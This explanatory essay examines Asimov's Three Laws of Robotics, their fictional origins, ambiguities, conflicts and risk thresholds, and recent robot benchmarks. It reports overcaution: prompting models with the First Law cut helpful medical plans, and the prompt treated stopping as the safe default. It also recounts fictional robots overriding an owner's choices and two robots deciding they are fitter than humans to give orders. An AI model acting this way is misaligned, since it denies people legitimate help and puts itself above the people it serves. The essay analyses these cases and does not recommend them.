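# Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and the ethics codes written for real robots

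## What are the Three Laws, and what were they written for?

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules of conduct for robots that the American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) devised in the early 1940s for his short stories. They forbid a robot to harm people, require it to obey them, and require it to protect itself, in that order of importance. They are the best-known rules for robot behaviour, and people who write about the ethics of real robots often start from them, though many who have drafted codes for robot builders start by rejecting them. Asimov wrote the laws to replace one kind of robot story with another, not as a proposal to engineers.

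### The wording and the order of rank

The three laws first appeared together in "Runaround", a story in the March 1942 issue of the magazine *Astounding*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* prints the text, which comes to this, mostly in Asimov's own words:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being", and it may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. It "must obey orders given it by human beings", unless obeying them "would conflict with the First Law".
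3. It "must protect its own existence", but only so far as doing this "does not conflict with the First or Second Law".

The First Law bans robots from injuring people and, in its inaction clause, requires them to help anyone in danger, even without an order. In the podcast episode *The Laws Of Robotics*, the human-robot interaction researcher Bartneck (2021) asked the philosopher Sean Welsh to explain the difference. Welsh described a robot on its way to buy milk that passes a child drowning in a pond. The robot did not push the child in and has no order to pull the child out, but the inaction clause forbids it to walk on. Asimov later traced the clause to "The Latest Decalogue", a satirical poem by the Victorian poet Arthur Hugh Clough about people who would never kill but see no need to make an effort to keep anyone alive.

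The exceptions in the Second and Third Laws rank the three laws. If an owner tells a robot to beat a guest with a stick, it must refuse, because the ban on injury outranks obedience. If the owner tells it to take itself apart, it must comply, because obedience outranks its own survival. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), a two-part analysis for computer professionals, adds a qualification from the stories that a robot need not obey an order to destroy itself if its loss would harm a human. It also may not injure an attacker to defend itself. As printed, then, the laws have strict priority. A robot choosing between two actions would first compare the harm to people. It would consider its orders only if the harm were equal, and its own safety only if both actions also obeyed those orders equally well.

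Asimov did not treat the wording as fixed. In a recording that Bartneck plays, he recites a Second Law under which a robot obeys only "qualified personnel", and he justifies the Third on the ground that a robot is "an expensive piece of equipment". His largest change came in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), where he placed a new rule above the other three and numbered it zero:

0. A robot "may not harm humanity", and it may not, "by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm".

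The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds the idea of the Zeroth Law already in "The Evitable Conflict", a story of June 1950 in which vast, immobile machines do very small harms to individuals for the good of everyone. Adding the Zeroth Law also meant revising the other laws. In the 1985 set, which Clarke prints in full, the First Law lets a robot injure a person when the Zeroth Law requires it.

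### The story Asimov was tired of

By 1940 the robot that turns on its maker was a stock character. The idea goes back at least to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and the golem of Jewish legend, a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life as a protector but then loses control of. The word "robot" comes from a story with the same plot, the Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which factory-made workers rebel and wipe out humanity. Čapek took the word from *robota*, forced labour.

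*A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop, 1987) describes Asimov in 1940 as a 20-year-old fan from Brooklyn who had read too many stories about robots turning on their creators. Asimov's own explanation is a recollection from 1964. He granted that knowledge has its dangers but did not think the right answer was to retreat from it. A competent maker would build in safeguards. "My robots were machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers," he wrote, and none of them would turn on its creator merely to repeat the punishment of Faust.

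Asimov credited John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, with formulating all three laws in a conversation in December 1940. Campbell disagreed, saying that the laws were already implicit in Asimov's robot stories, beginning with "Strange Playfellow" (September 1940, later renamed "Robbie"), and only needed stating. Years later, their friend Randall Garrett suggested that the laws came out of the partnership between Asimov and Campbell, and Asimov liked that version.

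Sources date the Laws differently because they developed gradually. Clarke calls them the "1940 Laws", dating them from the conversation. The First Law appeared alone in "Liar!" in May 1941, and the full set followed in "Runaround" in March 1942. The collection *I, Robot*, which some writers treat as the origin, came out only in December 1950.

Waldrop wrote in 1987 that, thanks to Asimov, one almost never read about robots turning mindlessly on their masters any more. Barthelmess and Furbach (2014), in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, still call machines that go crazy or seize power a very common plot. They also find Asimov's remedy odd. If a maker has to install laws to protect himself, the robot must be dangerous without them, so the design is based on the fear that Asimov wanted to dispel. The observation is fair, but it probably wouldn't have troubled Asimov. An engineer who fits a guard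 to a saw also assumes that the saw is dangerous, but not that it is hostile.

### Pushes in the brain

Within the fiction, the numbered sentences are a summary for humans. Asimov's robots do not look them up and interpret them, because the manufacturer builds the laws into the circuits of their "positronic" brains, imaginary hardware made of platinum and iridium. Clarke explains that this circuitry physically prevents a robot from breaking the laws, and that the thought of doing so should never arise. In that respect the laws are more like a design specification than a statute, which citizens can break.

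The robots' circuits weigh the laws against each other instead of applying them in strict priority. In "Runaround" a character explains that "different positronic potentials in the brain" settle conflicts between the rules. The term "potential" comes from electricity and suggests several pushes acting on the robot at once. The strength of each push depends on how grave the danger is, how firmly the human gave the order and how the builders set up that robot. The robot in "Runaround" has an unusually strong drive to protect itself and has received only a casual order, so the two pushes can balance. Under strict priority, even a casual order would override any amount of danger to the robot.

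In Asimov's later novels, the self-protection rule is stronger on some planets, where a robot will question an order to destroy itself and wait for a good reason. Harm that a robot causes by acting generally weighs more than harm it permits by doing nothing, so the two halves of the First Law differ in strength, although its wording doesn't show this. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the manufacturer leaves out the inaction clause. The text of the laws is therefore only a rough guide to how the fictional robots decide. Ranking the laws and weighing them can lead to opposite decisions in the same case, so anyone who proposes to install "Asimov's laws" in a real machine would first have to say which method they mean.

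The wording of the laws is also deliberately loose. Asimov was pleased to find "just enough ambiguity in the Three Laws to provide the conflicts and uncertainties" that new stories needed, and relieved that he could always find another angle in a few dozen words. Many of the stories are puzzles in which a robot behaves strangely and the human characters work out which reading of "human" or which conflict between laws would explain it. These plots would not work if the laws never failed. Bartneck defends Asimov on this point, arguing that nobody can accuse him of overlooking weaknesses he spent decades exploiting. Clarke concedes that it may seem unfair to subject a literary device to engineering analysis, but he does so because the laws are so familiar to working roboticists and software developers that they may influence real designs, if only subconsciously.

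### The laws as rules for any tool

Asimov claimed that the laws apply to every tool that human beings use. He made the claim in *Isaac Asimov And The Three Laws* (1981), a one-page guest commentary he contributed that November to Compute!, a magazine for owners of home computers. He took no credit for foresight, writing that the laws were "obvious from the start" and that he merely happened to be the person who put them into short sentences.

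Asimov applies the same ranking to a knife, with safety, effectiveness and durability in place of harm, obedience and self-protection. A knife must above all be safe, so the cutler gives it a handle. It must be effective, so it gets a sharp edge, provided that the edge does not compromise safety. It must also last, so the cutler chooses a tough material that will not snap or go blunt, provided that this does not compromise safety or effectiveness. Asimov then applies the scheme to the United States Constitution, whose framers wanted a document that would not expose Americans to tyranny, would respond to their needs and could survive new times through amendment. He also applies it to a person's attitude to diet, exercise and work. When people asked whether the laws would one day govern robots able to choose among courses of action, he said yes, because rational people have no other way of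 dealing with robots or anything else, though he added, sadly, that human beings are not always rational.

This comparison describes good design well, but it leaves out much of what the Laws require of a robot. A knife's handle protects the person holding it, whereas the First Law protects every human being, including anyone the user might attack. The First Law also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and a knife has no duty to rescue anybody. Nor can a knife refuse to cut what its user wants cut, while the exception in the Second Law exists so that a robot will refuse an order to commit murder.

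Comparing robots to tools also changes who has to follow the laws. The cutler, not the knife, follows what Asimov calls the first law of "knifedom", by fitting a handle. Applied to robots in the same way, the First Law would require the factory to build robots that do not hurt people. Yet in the stories the robot itself has to recognise a human, foresee an injury and hold back, and in "Evidence" a character argues that the laws coincide with the guiding principles of many of the world's ethical systems. Asimov seems never to have felt that he had to choose whether the laws describe a well-made product or a well-behaved agent.

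### Out of fiction

Other science-fiction writers quickly adopted the laws, and Asimov later observed that many of them relied on the laws without quoting them and expected readers to do the same. The best-documented influence on real engineering came through Joseph Engelberger, whose company Unimation developed the first industrial robot. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Engelberger, who loved Asimov's fiction, met the inventor George Devol at a party in 1956. Devol was unsure how to pitch his programmable device for moving objects, and Engelberger supposedly told him, "Sounds like a robot to me." The resulting arm, the Unimate, weighed 4,000 pounds and started work in a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961.

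At 84, Engelberger told Westfair Online that he had read everything Asimov wrote. Asimov had speculated that such a machine was possible, "and I said, 'Why don't I go ahead and build it?'" Engelberger was born in July 1925, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's obituary, *Joseph F. Engelberger, a Leader of the Robot Revolution, Dies at 90* (2015), so he was 25 when *I, Robot* appeared and cannot have read it as a teenager, contrary to an account that Clarke repeats. He may have read the magazine stories earlier, since the first came out when he was 15. Asimov's work inspired him to build a robot, but the laws contributed little to the machine. The early Unimate plucked hot parts from moulds by repeating programmed motions, and it could not weigh an order against the risk of injuring someone.

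Bartneck reports that when he talks to journalists or policymakers about how robots could act ethically, he often hears that Isaac Asimov already solved that problem. This is one researcher's experience, not a survey, but his explanation is plausible. He says Asimov's laws are "seductively simple" and most people understand them at first hearing. He also points out that hardly anyone has tried to use them in a robot.

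### Rules for robots and rules for their makers

The reply that Asimov has solved the problem also leaves unclear which problem is meant. Machine ethics is the attempt to give machines ethical principles, or a way of finding them, to guide their own choices. The robots in the stories are imaginary products of that attempt. A professional code sets out duties for the people who design, sell, deploy or use robots. The cutler who puts a handle on the knife is following this kind of rule, which doesn't require the knife to have ethics.

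Barthelmess and Furbach see no need to teach the laws to robots. Cars already protect people by detecting obstacles and braking by themselves, and nobody has claimed that they need Asimov's laws to do this. Barthelmess and Furbach worry far more about armed drones, which are built to harm people. They propose a ban on building or using robots that violate the First Law, modeled on the treaty against chemical weapons. An international ban is a matter for states and goes beyond any profession's code, but like those codes, it binds people rather than robots. A drone would not have to understand the First Law for the ban to work, whereas a robot that applied the law itself would need some way to tell what a human being is and what counts as harm.

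## Can a robot tell what counts as harm, a human or an order?

The ambiguity objection is that the Three Laws use everyday words but do not help a robot work out what those words cover in each case. A robot could follow all three laws faithfully and still do something nobody wanted, because it understood "harm", "human being" or "order" differently from the people around it. Clarke worked through the objection term by term, taking most of his cases from Asimov's own stories. He starts from the view that words rarely have one literal meaning that holds in every context, so a robot needs judgement to interpret even a short instruction, and the laws cannot remove that need.

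### Harm

The mind-reading robot in "Liar!" knows what each person around it hopes to hear and that the truth would hurt them. Since the First Law forbids it to hurt people, it lies. Clarke uses the story to show that a robot aware of human feelings would have to consider psychological harm as well as physical injury. In a later novel, even rejecting a friendly gesture counts as an injury. A robot cannot deliver bad news if hurt feelings count as harm, but it may freely insult its owner if they don't. Welsh, the philosopher on Bartneck's podcast, imagined building a robot that does this with personalised insults from the internet. He counted insults as harm, but far less severe than a beating, whereas the First Law does not rank harms by severity.

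A robot sometimes has to compare physical harms. In Asimov's first robot story, Robbie snatches Gloria, the little girl he looks after, out of the path of a tractor without slowing down, and knocks the breath out of her. Read strictly, the First Law forbids him both to wind her and to leave her where she is. According to Clarke, Robbie judged a moment of breathlessness to be the lesser harm. Few people would disagree with Robbie, but the law's wording includes no instruction to compare the two harms.

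The comparison gets harder when harm builds up slowly. Bartneck asked whether a robot should step in when he eats fast food. Welsh answered that one greasy burger does little damage, but one every night for ten or twenty years might cause a heart condition. A robot that judged each meal separately would therefore never object, but it would object every evening if it judged the whole habit.

### Human

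A manufacturer could change whom the First Law protects without changing its wording. Clarke points out that a robot's built-in description of a human being might refer to skin colour, height or accent. In *Robots and Empire*, the people of the planet Solaria build robots that recognise only speakers with a Solarian accent as human, so those robots can attack anyone else and still obey the First Law. The robots who discover this realise that the laws "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be", and they decide to count every member of *Homo sapiens* as human.

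Their definition closes the Solarian loophole but leaves other questions open. Clarke asks what happens as people gain more artificial parts and robots more human abilities. Bartneck raises the beginning and end of life, where people disagree bitterly about abortion and coma patients. A robot's designer cannot look up the answers to these disputes, and Welsh thought people, not robots, should make the decisions.

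Defining a human by mental qualities instead of biology is also dangerous, as Asimov showed in his 1974 story ". . . That Thou Art Mindful of Him". Two robots agree that they must obey humans whose mind, character and knowledge make them fit to give orders. They then decide to ignore physical form when judging who is human. Each robot concludes that the other qualifies as human and is fitter to give orders than people are.

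### Orders

An order can go wrong even when the robot recognises the speaker and hears every word. In one story, someone tells a robot to pull a bar towards itself "firmly". The speaker means as firmly as a person would, but doesn't think to say so. The robot is much stronger than a person, so it bends the bar and wrecks the controls of a hyperspace experiment.

Clarke adds that a robot must first tell an order from a casual request. He notes that some writers solved this by giving their robots a button marked "Implement Order". Orders to wait are also a problem, because a robot told to do nothing until it hears its name might start up when two people mention it in conversation. A human would stop waiting once it was clear that the call could never come, but a robot that took the order literally might not. If waiting also suspended the First Law, a burglar could disable a robot guard by telling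 it to wait.

Real instructions leave out just as much. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey of models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, gives the example "clean this up". The speaker has not said what to clean, where to put it, how or when. People fill these gaps from habit and from knowing each other. A robot has to fill them before it can obey the Second Law.

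### What the robot does not know

Clarke describes a murder from Asimov's fiction that even perfect definitions would not prevent. A person tells one robot to add a poisonous chemical to a glass of milk, then tells another robot to serve the milk, and the drinker dies. The first robot does not know that anyone will drink the milk, and the second does not know that it is poisoned.

Elijah Baley, the detective in *The Naked Sun* (1957), accuses roboticists of defrauding the public by leaving words out of the First Law. His corrected law forbids a robot only from doing what would, "to its knowledge", injure someone, and requires it to step in only when it knows that a person is in danger. Asimov's robots can follow this version, but it guarantees much less than the original. Ordinary owners might still be safe from a robot's own decisions, but anyone who can divide a crime into innocent-looking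 steps can use robots to commit it.

Baley's wording also leaves open how much a robot must find out before it acts. A robot that tested every drink would catch the poison but would serve milk very slowly. In Clarke's other example, a robot without first-aid training moves an accident victim while trying to help and breaks the person's spinal cord. To avoid this, the robot would need to know that it lacked the relevant knowledge. Welsh thought it a serious weakness of robots outside the laboratory that they "don't know what they don't know".

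### Where does the duty to help stop?

A robot can usually comply with the ban on injury by standing still. The inaction clause removes that option by requiring the robot to protect every human being it can. The clause sets no limit on how far away the person is or how minor the harm, and it does not favour the robot's owner over a stranger.

Welsh showed the consequence using an argument from the philosopher Peter Singer, who holds that if we must rescue a child drowning in front of us, we must also save distant children by giving to charity. Welsh imagined a household robot, bought to do the laundry and take out the rubbish, that leaves for Africa to rescue children and charges its owner's card for the trip. He took this as a reason to distinguish a robot servant from a robot citizen and give the servant a narrower job. That distinction seems right, but Asimov didn't make it. If the First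 Law always takes priority over the Second, a robot would rarely carry out its owner's orders, because there is nearly always someone in danger it could help.

Asimov recognised one limit to the First Law, which does not apply when a robot knows it is powerless to prevent a harm. The robot therefore need not destroy itself in a useless rescue. This exception covers fewer cases as robots become more capable, because a robot with a telephone and access to a bank account is powerless in very few emergencies.

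Deleting the First Law's inaction clause, as the manufacturer does in "Little Lost Robot", also causes problems. The change stops robots from "rescuing" people who work for short periods in gamma radiation that does them little harm. But a robot without the clause could release a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it was fast enough to catch it. Letting go would not break the law, because the robot could still prevent the injury. Once the weight was falling, the robot could choose not to catch it. A workable clause would have to cover dangers that the robot itself creates without requiring it to respond to every other danger, and someone would have to decide where between those extremes the duty ends.

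### A robot and a steep walk

The clause also has no exception for people who accept a risk to themselves. Suppose an 82-year-old woman of sound mind lives at home with a care robot. She knows she is unsteady, but one morning she decides to walk up a steep path where she might fall.

The robot can foresee the fall, so the First Law requires it to act. It could lock the door, hold her arm or telephone her son. If she tells it to leave her alone, it must disobey, because the First Law overrides the Second Law's duty to follow orders. The ban on injury would require a gentle method, but the method would still have to work. If the robot instead respects her autonomy, meaning her right to run her own life, it may warn her that the path is slippery and offer to come along, but it has to let her go alone if she still wants to.

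The philosopher Tom Sorell argued from this kind of case in The Conversation in 2017. He accepts that Asimov's laws would suit a care robot meant mainly to keep an elderly person safe. But care robots are often also meant to help people act on their own choices for as long as possible, and a robot with that purpose has to tolerate some danger to its owner. An older person can rationally prefer living with the after-effects of a fall to constant monitoring, and a robot that deferred to her judgement would break the First Law. Sorell concludes that the laws are not an adequate ethical basis for robots' dealings with people. He also thinks that respect rules out telling others what she is doing, so the call to her son would be wrong too.

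A defender of the First Law could reply that being locked in is also a harm, perhaps a worse one than a sprained ankle, so a robot that compared the two might well let her go. This would often give the right result, but for the wrong reason. The robot would still bolt the door if it calculated that the fall would be slightly worse than the frustration. On Sorell's view, the decision is hers even when someone else would weigh the risks differently.

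He restricts the argument to competent adults and to choices that result in only minor injury, but these limits are hard to apply. When she puts on her coat, nobody knows whether a fall would bruise her or break her hip, so the robot would need a rule about acceptable risk rather than actual injury. It would also need a way to judge whether she is competent. Neither difficulty justifies the First Law, because a human carer faces both and we do not usually conclude that the carer should lock the door.

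People who live and work in elder care seem to share much of Sorell's view. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) found that residents, relatives and staff all ranked a resident's autonomy above care. One relative said of a robot that encourages residents to attend therapy, "It should motivate but not decide." But when they discussed a resident whom the staff could not find afterwards, safety came first. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) reports earlier research in which many older adults preferred systems that left the decision to use a function entirely to them, and wanted to be able to switch the system off.

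A robot's warning someone about a danger is easier to defend than its physically stopping them. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a systematic review, quotes a 2012 paper by Sharkey and Sharkey, who would let a robot warn an older person about a dangerous activity but fear that physical restraint could lead to "authoritarian robotics". *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) considers a different case, in which a resident asks a care-home robot for cigarettes although the home forbids smoking. Refusing to fetch them would not restrain the resident, and the home must also keep its other residents safe. But a blunt refusal could humiliate the resident, so the proposal has the robot explain why it disobeys.

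### What robots can now see and understand

The examples so far assume that robots can see and hear well. In 2009 the roboticist Robin Murphy and David Woods, who studies how people work with automated systems, called the First Law moot because real robots could not infallibly recognise people, perceive their intentions or reliably interpret a scene. Commercial systems still struggled to identify the face of someone standing in a fixed position. Many robots that supposedly recognised humans were detecting heat and motion, which works only in restricted settings. Robots also had trouble understanding orders, as the Second Law requires. Computers could turn speech into words and handle well-structured tasks, but they could not hold an open-ended conversation, and people also give directions with gestures, posture and facial expressions.

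Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, have made much of this objection out of date. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 750 episodes in which they controlled a simulated household robot. For example, when a resident says "It's arctic here", the robot should turn on the heating. Six leading models handled indirect remarks and ambiguous instructions correctly in about 88% of episodes on average. Progress has been quick. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, passed 24% of all episodes, while GPT-6 Astra passed 84%.

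Working out what other people believe remains harder. The same six models averaged 66% on episodes that required the robot to keep track of what each resident had seen or heard, and individual models scored from 27% to 87%. Weiner and Korpan (2026), in *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, found similarly uneven performance on recordings of real encounters between people and robots. Gemini Robotics-ER, a model specialised for robots, beat the general-purpose GPT-4o-mini at detecting errors and competence but did worse on detailed social judgements. Weiner and Korpan suspect that inner states are harder to infer than visible cues, though comparing two different model families cannot establish the cause.

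The household test also doesn't measure whether a robot can identify people by itself, which is part of what Murphy and Woods doubted. Kim and colleagues tell the models who is speaking and put labelled boxes around recognised faces. The residents are simulated, and the robot never has to control real motors.

Robots can still misunderstand ambiguous orders. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions*, report that their system planned a suitable task more than 80% of the time for remarks such as "I'm thirsty". But a robot also needs to notice when it does not understand. *CLARA* (2026) found that large vision-language models without specific guidance overestimated how well they understood vague commands, often with results far from what the person wanted. Prompting them to ask clarifying questions helped, but the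 method has not yet been tried on robots moving through real environments. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), the models that control robot movement directly cannot reliably detect ambiguous or contradictory commands.

A high test score may not show that a robot followed its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) compared a standard robot model with one that saw the scene but never received the instruction. On three of four test sets, the model without instructions succeeded 86% to almost 100% of the time, close to the standard model, because each scene was paired with only one task. On the fourth, where the same scene could be paired with several tasks, it succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 97% for the standard model.

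Robots also have trouble keeping track of what they have done. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested the model in simulation and on eight real robot configurations, and found it strikingly capable at many handling tasks. But it often struggled to confirm that an action had physically succeeded, and it could lose track of side effects such as a refrigerator left open. It also sometimes acted on outdated information because its surroundings had changed while it was thinking. A robot needs to notice these things if it must not let anyone come to harm.

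Murphy and Woods were right about the robots of 2009, and they are still right about infallibility. But their claim that machines cannot follow ordinary speech or make sense of a room is out of date.

### Who decides what the words mean?

In the example of the steep walk, the robot saw the path, understood the woman and estimated the risk correctly. Better perception would not have settled the argument, because the robot still could not tell whether a risk she had chosen counts as harm it must prevent.

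One part of Kim and colleagues' benchmark gives the robot the customs of a Korean family celebrating the Lunar New Year, such as serving elders before children. On 11 episodes, they reversed the customs and tested seven models again. The models had passed 57 cases under the original customs, and they passed 56 of those same cases under the reversed ones. They could follow either rule about as well, so their ability to follow a rule gave no reason to prefer one over the other. Someone else had to supply the rule, just as the designers had to decide which outcome would count as appropriate in each episode.

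For harm, the missing decision can be a single number. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a benchmark for robots given hazardous instructions, takes its classification of threats from the Three Laws. It treats an instruction as unsafe if the resulting plan contains any action *a* for which

harm(*a*, *x*) > τ*ₓ*

where *x* is a person, an object or the robot itself, harm(*a*, *x*) is the estimated severity of the damage, and τ*ₓ* is the most damage that is acceptable for *x*. A better model can improve the estimate on the left. The threshold on the right is for people to set. The formula has no separate term for whether *x* agreed to the risk, and because it looks only at actions in the plan, it does not cover harm from doing nothing.

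Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, left three vision-language models to interpret the First Law. They asked the models to plan forceful movements on a human body, some harmful, such as breaking a wrist, and some helpful, such as setting a dislocated one, then repeated the requests with the First Law added to the prompt. Adding the law reduced harmful plans from 53% to 19% of responses, but also reduced helpful ones from 50% to 39%. In a separate system for controlling a robot's grip, it almost eliminated harmful grasps but cut helpful ones from 91% to 45%.

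These were models from early 2025, and newer ones may be better at telling treatment from assault. They would still have to determine whether a robot in someone's home should set a wrist at all. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that whether a robot should do such tasks depends partly on how soon the patient could get other care. They also went beyond Asimov's wording in their prompt by instructing the model to stop if it believed it might be violating the law. This treated stopping as the safe choice, although a patient left with a dislocated wrist has come to harm through inaction.

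## What happens when the laws conflict?

Even a robot that understood the Three Laws perfectly might be unable to obey them all at once. The laws are ranked to settle conflicts between them, as when an owner orders a robot to hurt a guest. But the ranking does not help when both of the robot's options fall under the same law. If two people are drowning at opposite ends of a lake, the First Law requires the robot to save both, and neither rescue outranks the other. The same problem arises under the Second Law when two people give opposite orders.

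### The robot that ran in circles

In *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are on the sunlit side of Mercury, where the photocells that shield their station from the heat are failing. They need selenium to repair them, and only their robot Speedy can stand the sun long enough to fetch it from a pool 17 miles away. Five hours after setting out, Speedy has not come back. Donovan has tracked it by radio for two hours, during which it has circled the pool four times. When the men get close enough to call to it, it quotes Gilbert and Sullivan and seems drunk.

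Powell works out that carbon monoxide seeping from the ground near the pool would corrode Speedy's iron body. The manufacturer strengthened the Third Law in Speedy's model because it costs as much as a battleship, and Donovan gave his order only as a matter of routine. The danger grows as Speedy gets closer to the pool, until the Third Law's push to retreat balances the order to advance.

Asimov gives no formula, but an invented one can illustrate how this works. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength *k*, and the danger pushes it away with strength *c*/*d*², where *d* is its distance from the pool and *c* combines the amount of gas with the strength of the Third Law. Speedy stalls where the two are equal:

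*k* = *c*/*d*², so *d* = √(*c*/*k*)

With *k* = 1 and *c* = 100, the robot gets no closer than a distance of 10. The pull is stronger beyond that distance and brings the robot in, while the push is stronger inside it and drives the robot back. Neither force stops it from moving sideways, so it can run around the pool forever. An order from Donovan twice as strong would only have brought the robot to a distance of about 7.

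The engineers try to break the balance by increasing the danger. They have two older robots throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat, and Speedy runs from the gas towards the men. When the gas drifts away, Speedy goes back to its circle. In the formula, making *c* four times as large moves the balance out to 20, and restoring *c* to its original value returns the balance to 10. Powell realises that they have to "get outside both rules". He walks into the sun, which his suit can withstand for about twenty minutes, and calls out that he is dying. The First Law outweighs the other two, and Speedy carries him into the shade.

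The First Law had been relevant from the beginning, because both men would die without the selenium. But Donovan had told Speedy only that they needed some, so as far as the robot knew, it was weighing a routine order against its own safety.

Clarke compares the story to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it stands exactly between two equal piles of hay. Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* (2016), an essay by the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, finds another unintended balance in Asimov's "Catch That Rabbit". It also cites "Escape!", in which the robopsychologist Susan Calvin weakens the First Law so that a robot can design a spaceship drive that temporarily kills its pilots. A law that works by its strength can therefore be too weak for the situation, or someone can weaken it. People also weigh their duties, and philosophers call those that give way to stronger ones prima facie duties.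 But a person who noticed that they were walking in circles would probably stop and think again.

Strict priority among the laws would have prevented Speedy's deadlock by sending it straight to the pool, however much gas there was. It might have corroded there, leaving the men with neither selenium nor robot. The manufacturer had strengthened Speedy's Third Law because such a machine was "not a thing to be lightly destroyed". Clarke notes that the laws generally leave a robot free to ask for clarification, so Speedy could have resolved the deadlock by walking back and asking how badly the men needed the selenium.

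### Two people and one law

No ranking of the laws helps a robot that can save only one of two people in equal danger. Researchers later staged this dilemma with physical robots. In Asimov's novels, a robot that faces such a contradiction can go into "mental freeze-out", or "roblock" for short. In "Liar!", according to Robohub, Calvin destroys the lying robot's brain by forcing it to confront the dilemma that it cannot avoid hurting people.

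Asimov's later robots avoid freezing by choosing at random between options that are exactly equally bad. Clarke agrees that a robot would need such a routine, and suggests that it could also change its situation slightly, for instance by moving a short distance, and then reassess the options. This second method would not have freed Speedy, because after any small step he would return to the point where the conflicting laws balance.

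Choosing at random is reasonable when the options are truly tied, but few emergencies are like that. One swimmer may be closer, or one person may be likely to break a leg while another has a small chance of dying. Clarke finds Asimov's stories inconsistent about how a robot should compare a probable small harm with an improbable large one. The stories are also inconsistent about whether some people's safety matters more than others'. One character says that a robot may not judge whether anyone deserves to die, while a robot in another story tells its human companion that it must protect that person ahead of anyone else. The robot also has to decide how long to think. More information might reveal a better rescue, but the people in danger might die while the robot gathers it.

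Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes a self-driving car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but does not involve the bus. It can hit the bus head-on, a moderate crash for both vehicles. It can also try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash if the bus swerves back but will probably end in a severe one. The First Law offers no way to choose, because every option is likely to hurt somebody. Goodall's sketch of a solution gives each path *X* a score:

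f(*X*) = Σ *s*(*x*) · P(*x* | *X*)

Here *x* is a possible outcome of taking that path, P(*x* | *X*) is its probability and *s*(*x*) is its severity. The car takes the path with the lowest total.

Goodall considers the outcomes and probabilities the hardest part technically and the severities the hardest part morally. Suppose driving off the bridge scores 10 and squeezing past scores 18. The car hits the bus if the designers give the head-on crash an 8, but drives off the bridge in the same situation if they give it a 12. Goodall asks whether that score should depend on how many passengers the bus carries, or on whether they are children.

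Clarke points out that when people give a robot contradictory orders, the laws give no one priority, not even the robot's owner. An owner could order a robot to ignore strangers, but a stranger could then cancel the order. One of Asimov's characters asks whether a robot must obey a child, a criminal, or a decent person who gives an order without understanding its consequences. Someone could also create a conflict on purpose by threatening to kill himself unless the robot injures somebody else. The First Law would then forbid the robot both to comply and to refuse.

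### A cup of coffee

Strict priority causes more trouble between the First Law and the Second than it does in Speedy's case. Suppose an owner asks for a cup of coffee, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the robot will scald someone while bringing it. Standing still carries no such risk, so under strict priority the robot stands still, even if the owner insists.

The same reasoning rules out most useful work. Goodall observes that a driverless car bound by the First Law might never leave the driveway, because entering traffic always risks injury. Read literally, the law would even forbid the car to brake suddenly to avoid a collision, because its passengers could get whiplash. Clarke notes that the robots in the stories often cannot act without some risk to a human, so a useful robot has to judge how much risk is tolerable.

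A robot has to decide before anyone knows whether the coffee will spill, so it needs some policy about risk even if the First Law forbids only injuring people, not taking a small risk of injuring them. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, examined the policies open to people who believe in strict priority between moral reasons, which philosophers call lexical priority, and found problems with all of them. If the higher rule applies whenever there is any risk of breaking it, it forbids almost everything. If it applies only when a violation is certain, it hardly ever applies, because almost nothing is certain. Elijah Baley's corrected First Law, which covers only the injuries a robot knows it would cause, has this second problem if knowing means being certain, since it would allow a 99% chance of scalding the owner.

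Huemer's remaining option is a threshold, a level of risk above which the robot may not follow its orders. If the threshold is one in 100,000, the robot may fetch a cup of coffee, since each trip carries a one-in-a-million risk of a scald. But if eleven people in an office each want a cup, the chance of at least one scald rises to about 1.1 in 100,000, so the robot may fetch any one of the cups but not all of them. Huemer regards this as a paradox, because two acts that are each permissible whether or not one does the other should also be permissible together.

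The total risk is greater for a manufacturer. If a million households each have such a robot and order one cup a day, the robots will scald someone about once a day on average, even though no single errand exceeds the limit. Huemer makes a similar point about criminal courts. A court that convicts on anything less than certainty will almost surely punish some innocent people, so someone who thinks it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent will struggle to defend having courts at all. A robot's designers could measure risk per day or per thousand robots instead of per errand, but the Three Laws don't specify which measure to use.

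Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, is more hopeful about the mathematics. One way to give saving lives absolute priority is to treat a death as infinitely bad, but this method cannot distinguish large risks from small ones. Suppose a doctor can choose between three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, 1% or one in 100 million chance of killing the patient. Multiplying an infinite loss by any of these chances still gives an infinite loss, so the calculation rates all three drugs as equally bad. Scoring deaths and lesser harms on separate scales, and comparing deaths first, correctly ranks the safest drug best. But it would still forbid a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, since the drive might kill someone.

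Smith therefore also allows people to ignore negligible risks. He would judge whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, not by how improbable it is. If his method works, strict priority can be applied to risks without contradiction. Someone would still have to decide how abnormal a scald must be before a robot may ignore the danger, and the laws contain no standard for deciding this.

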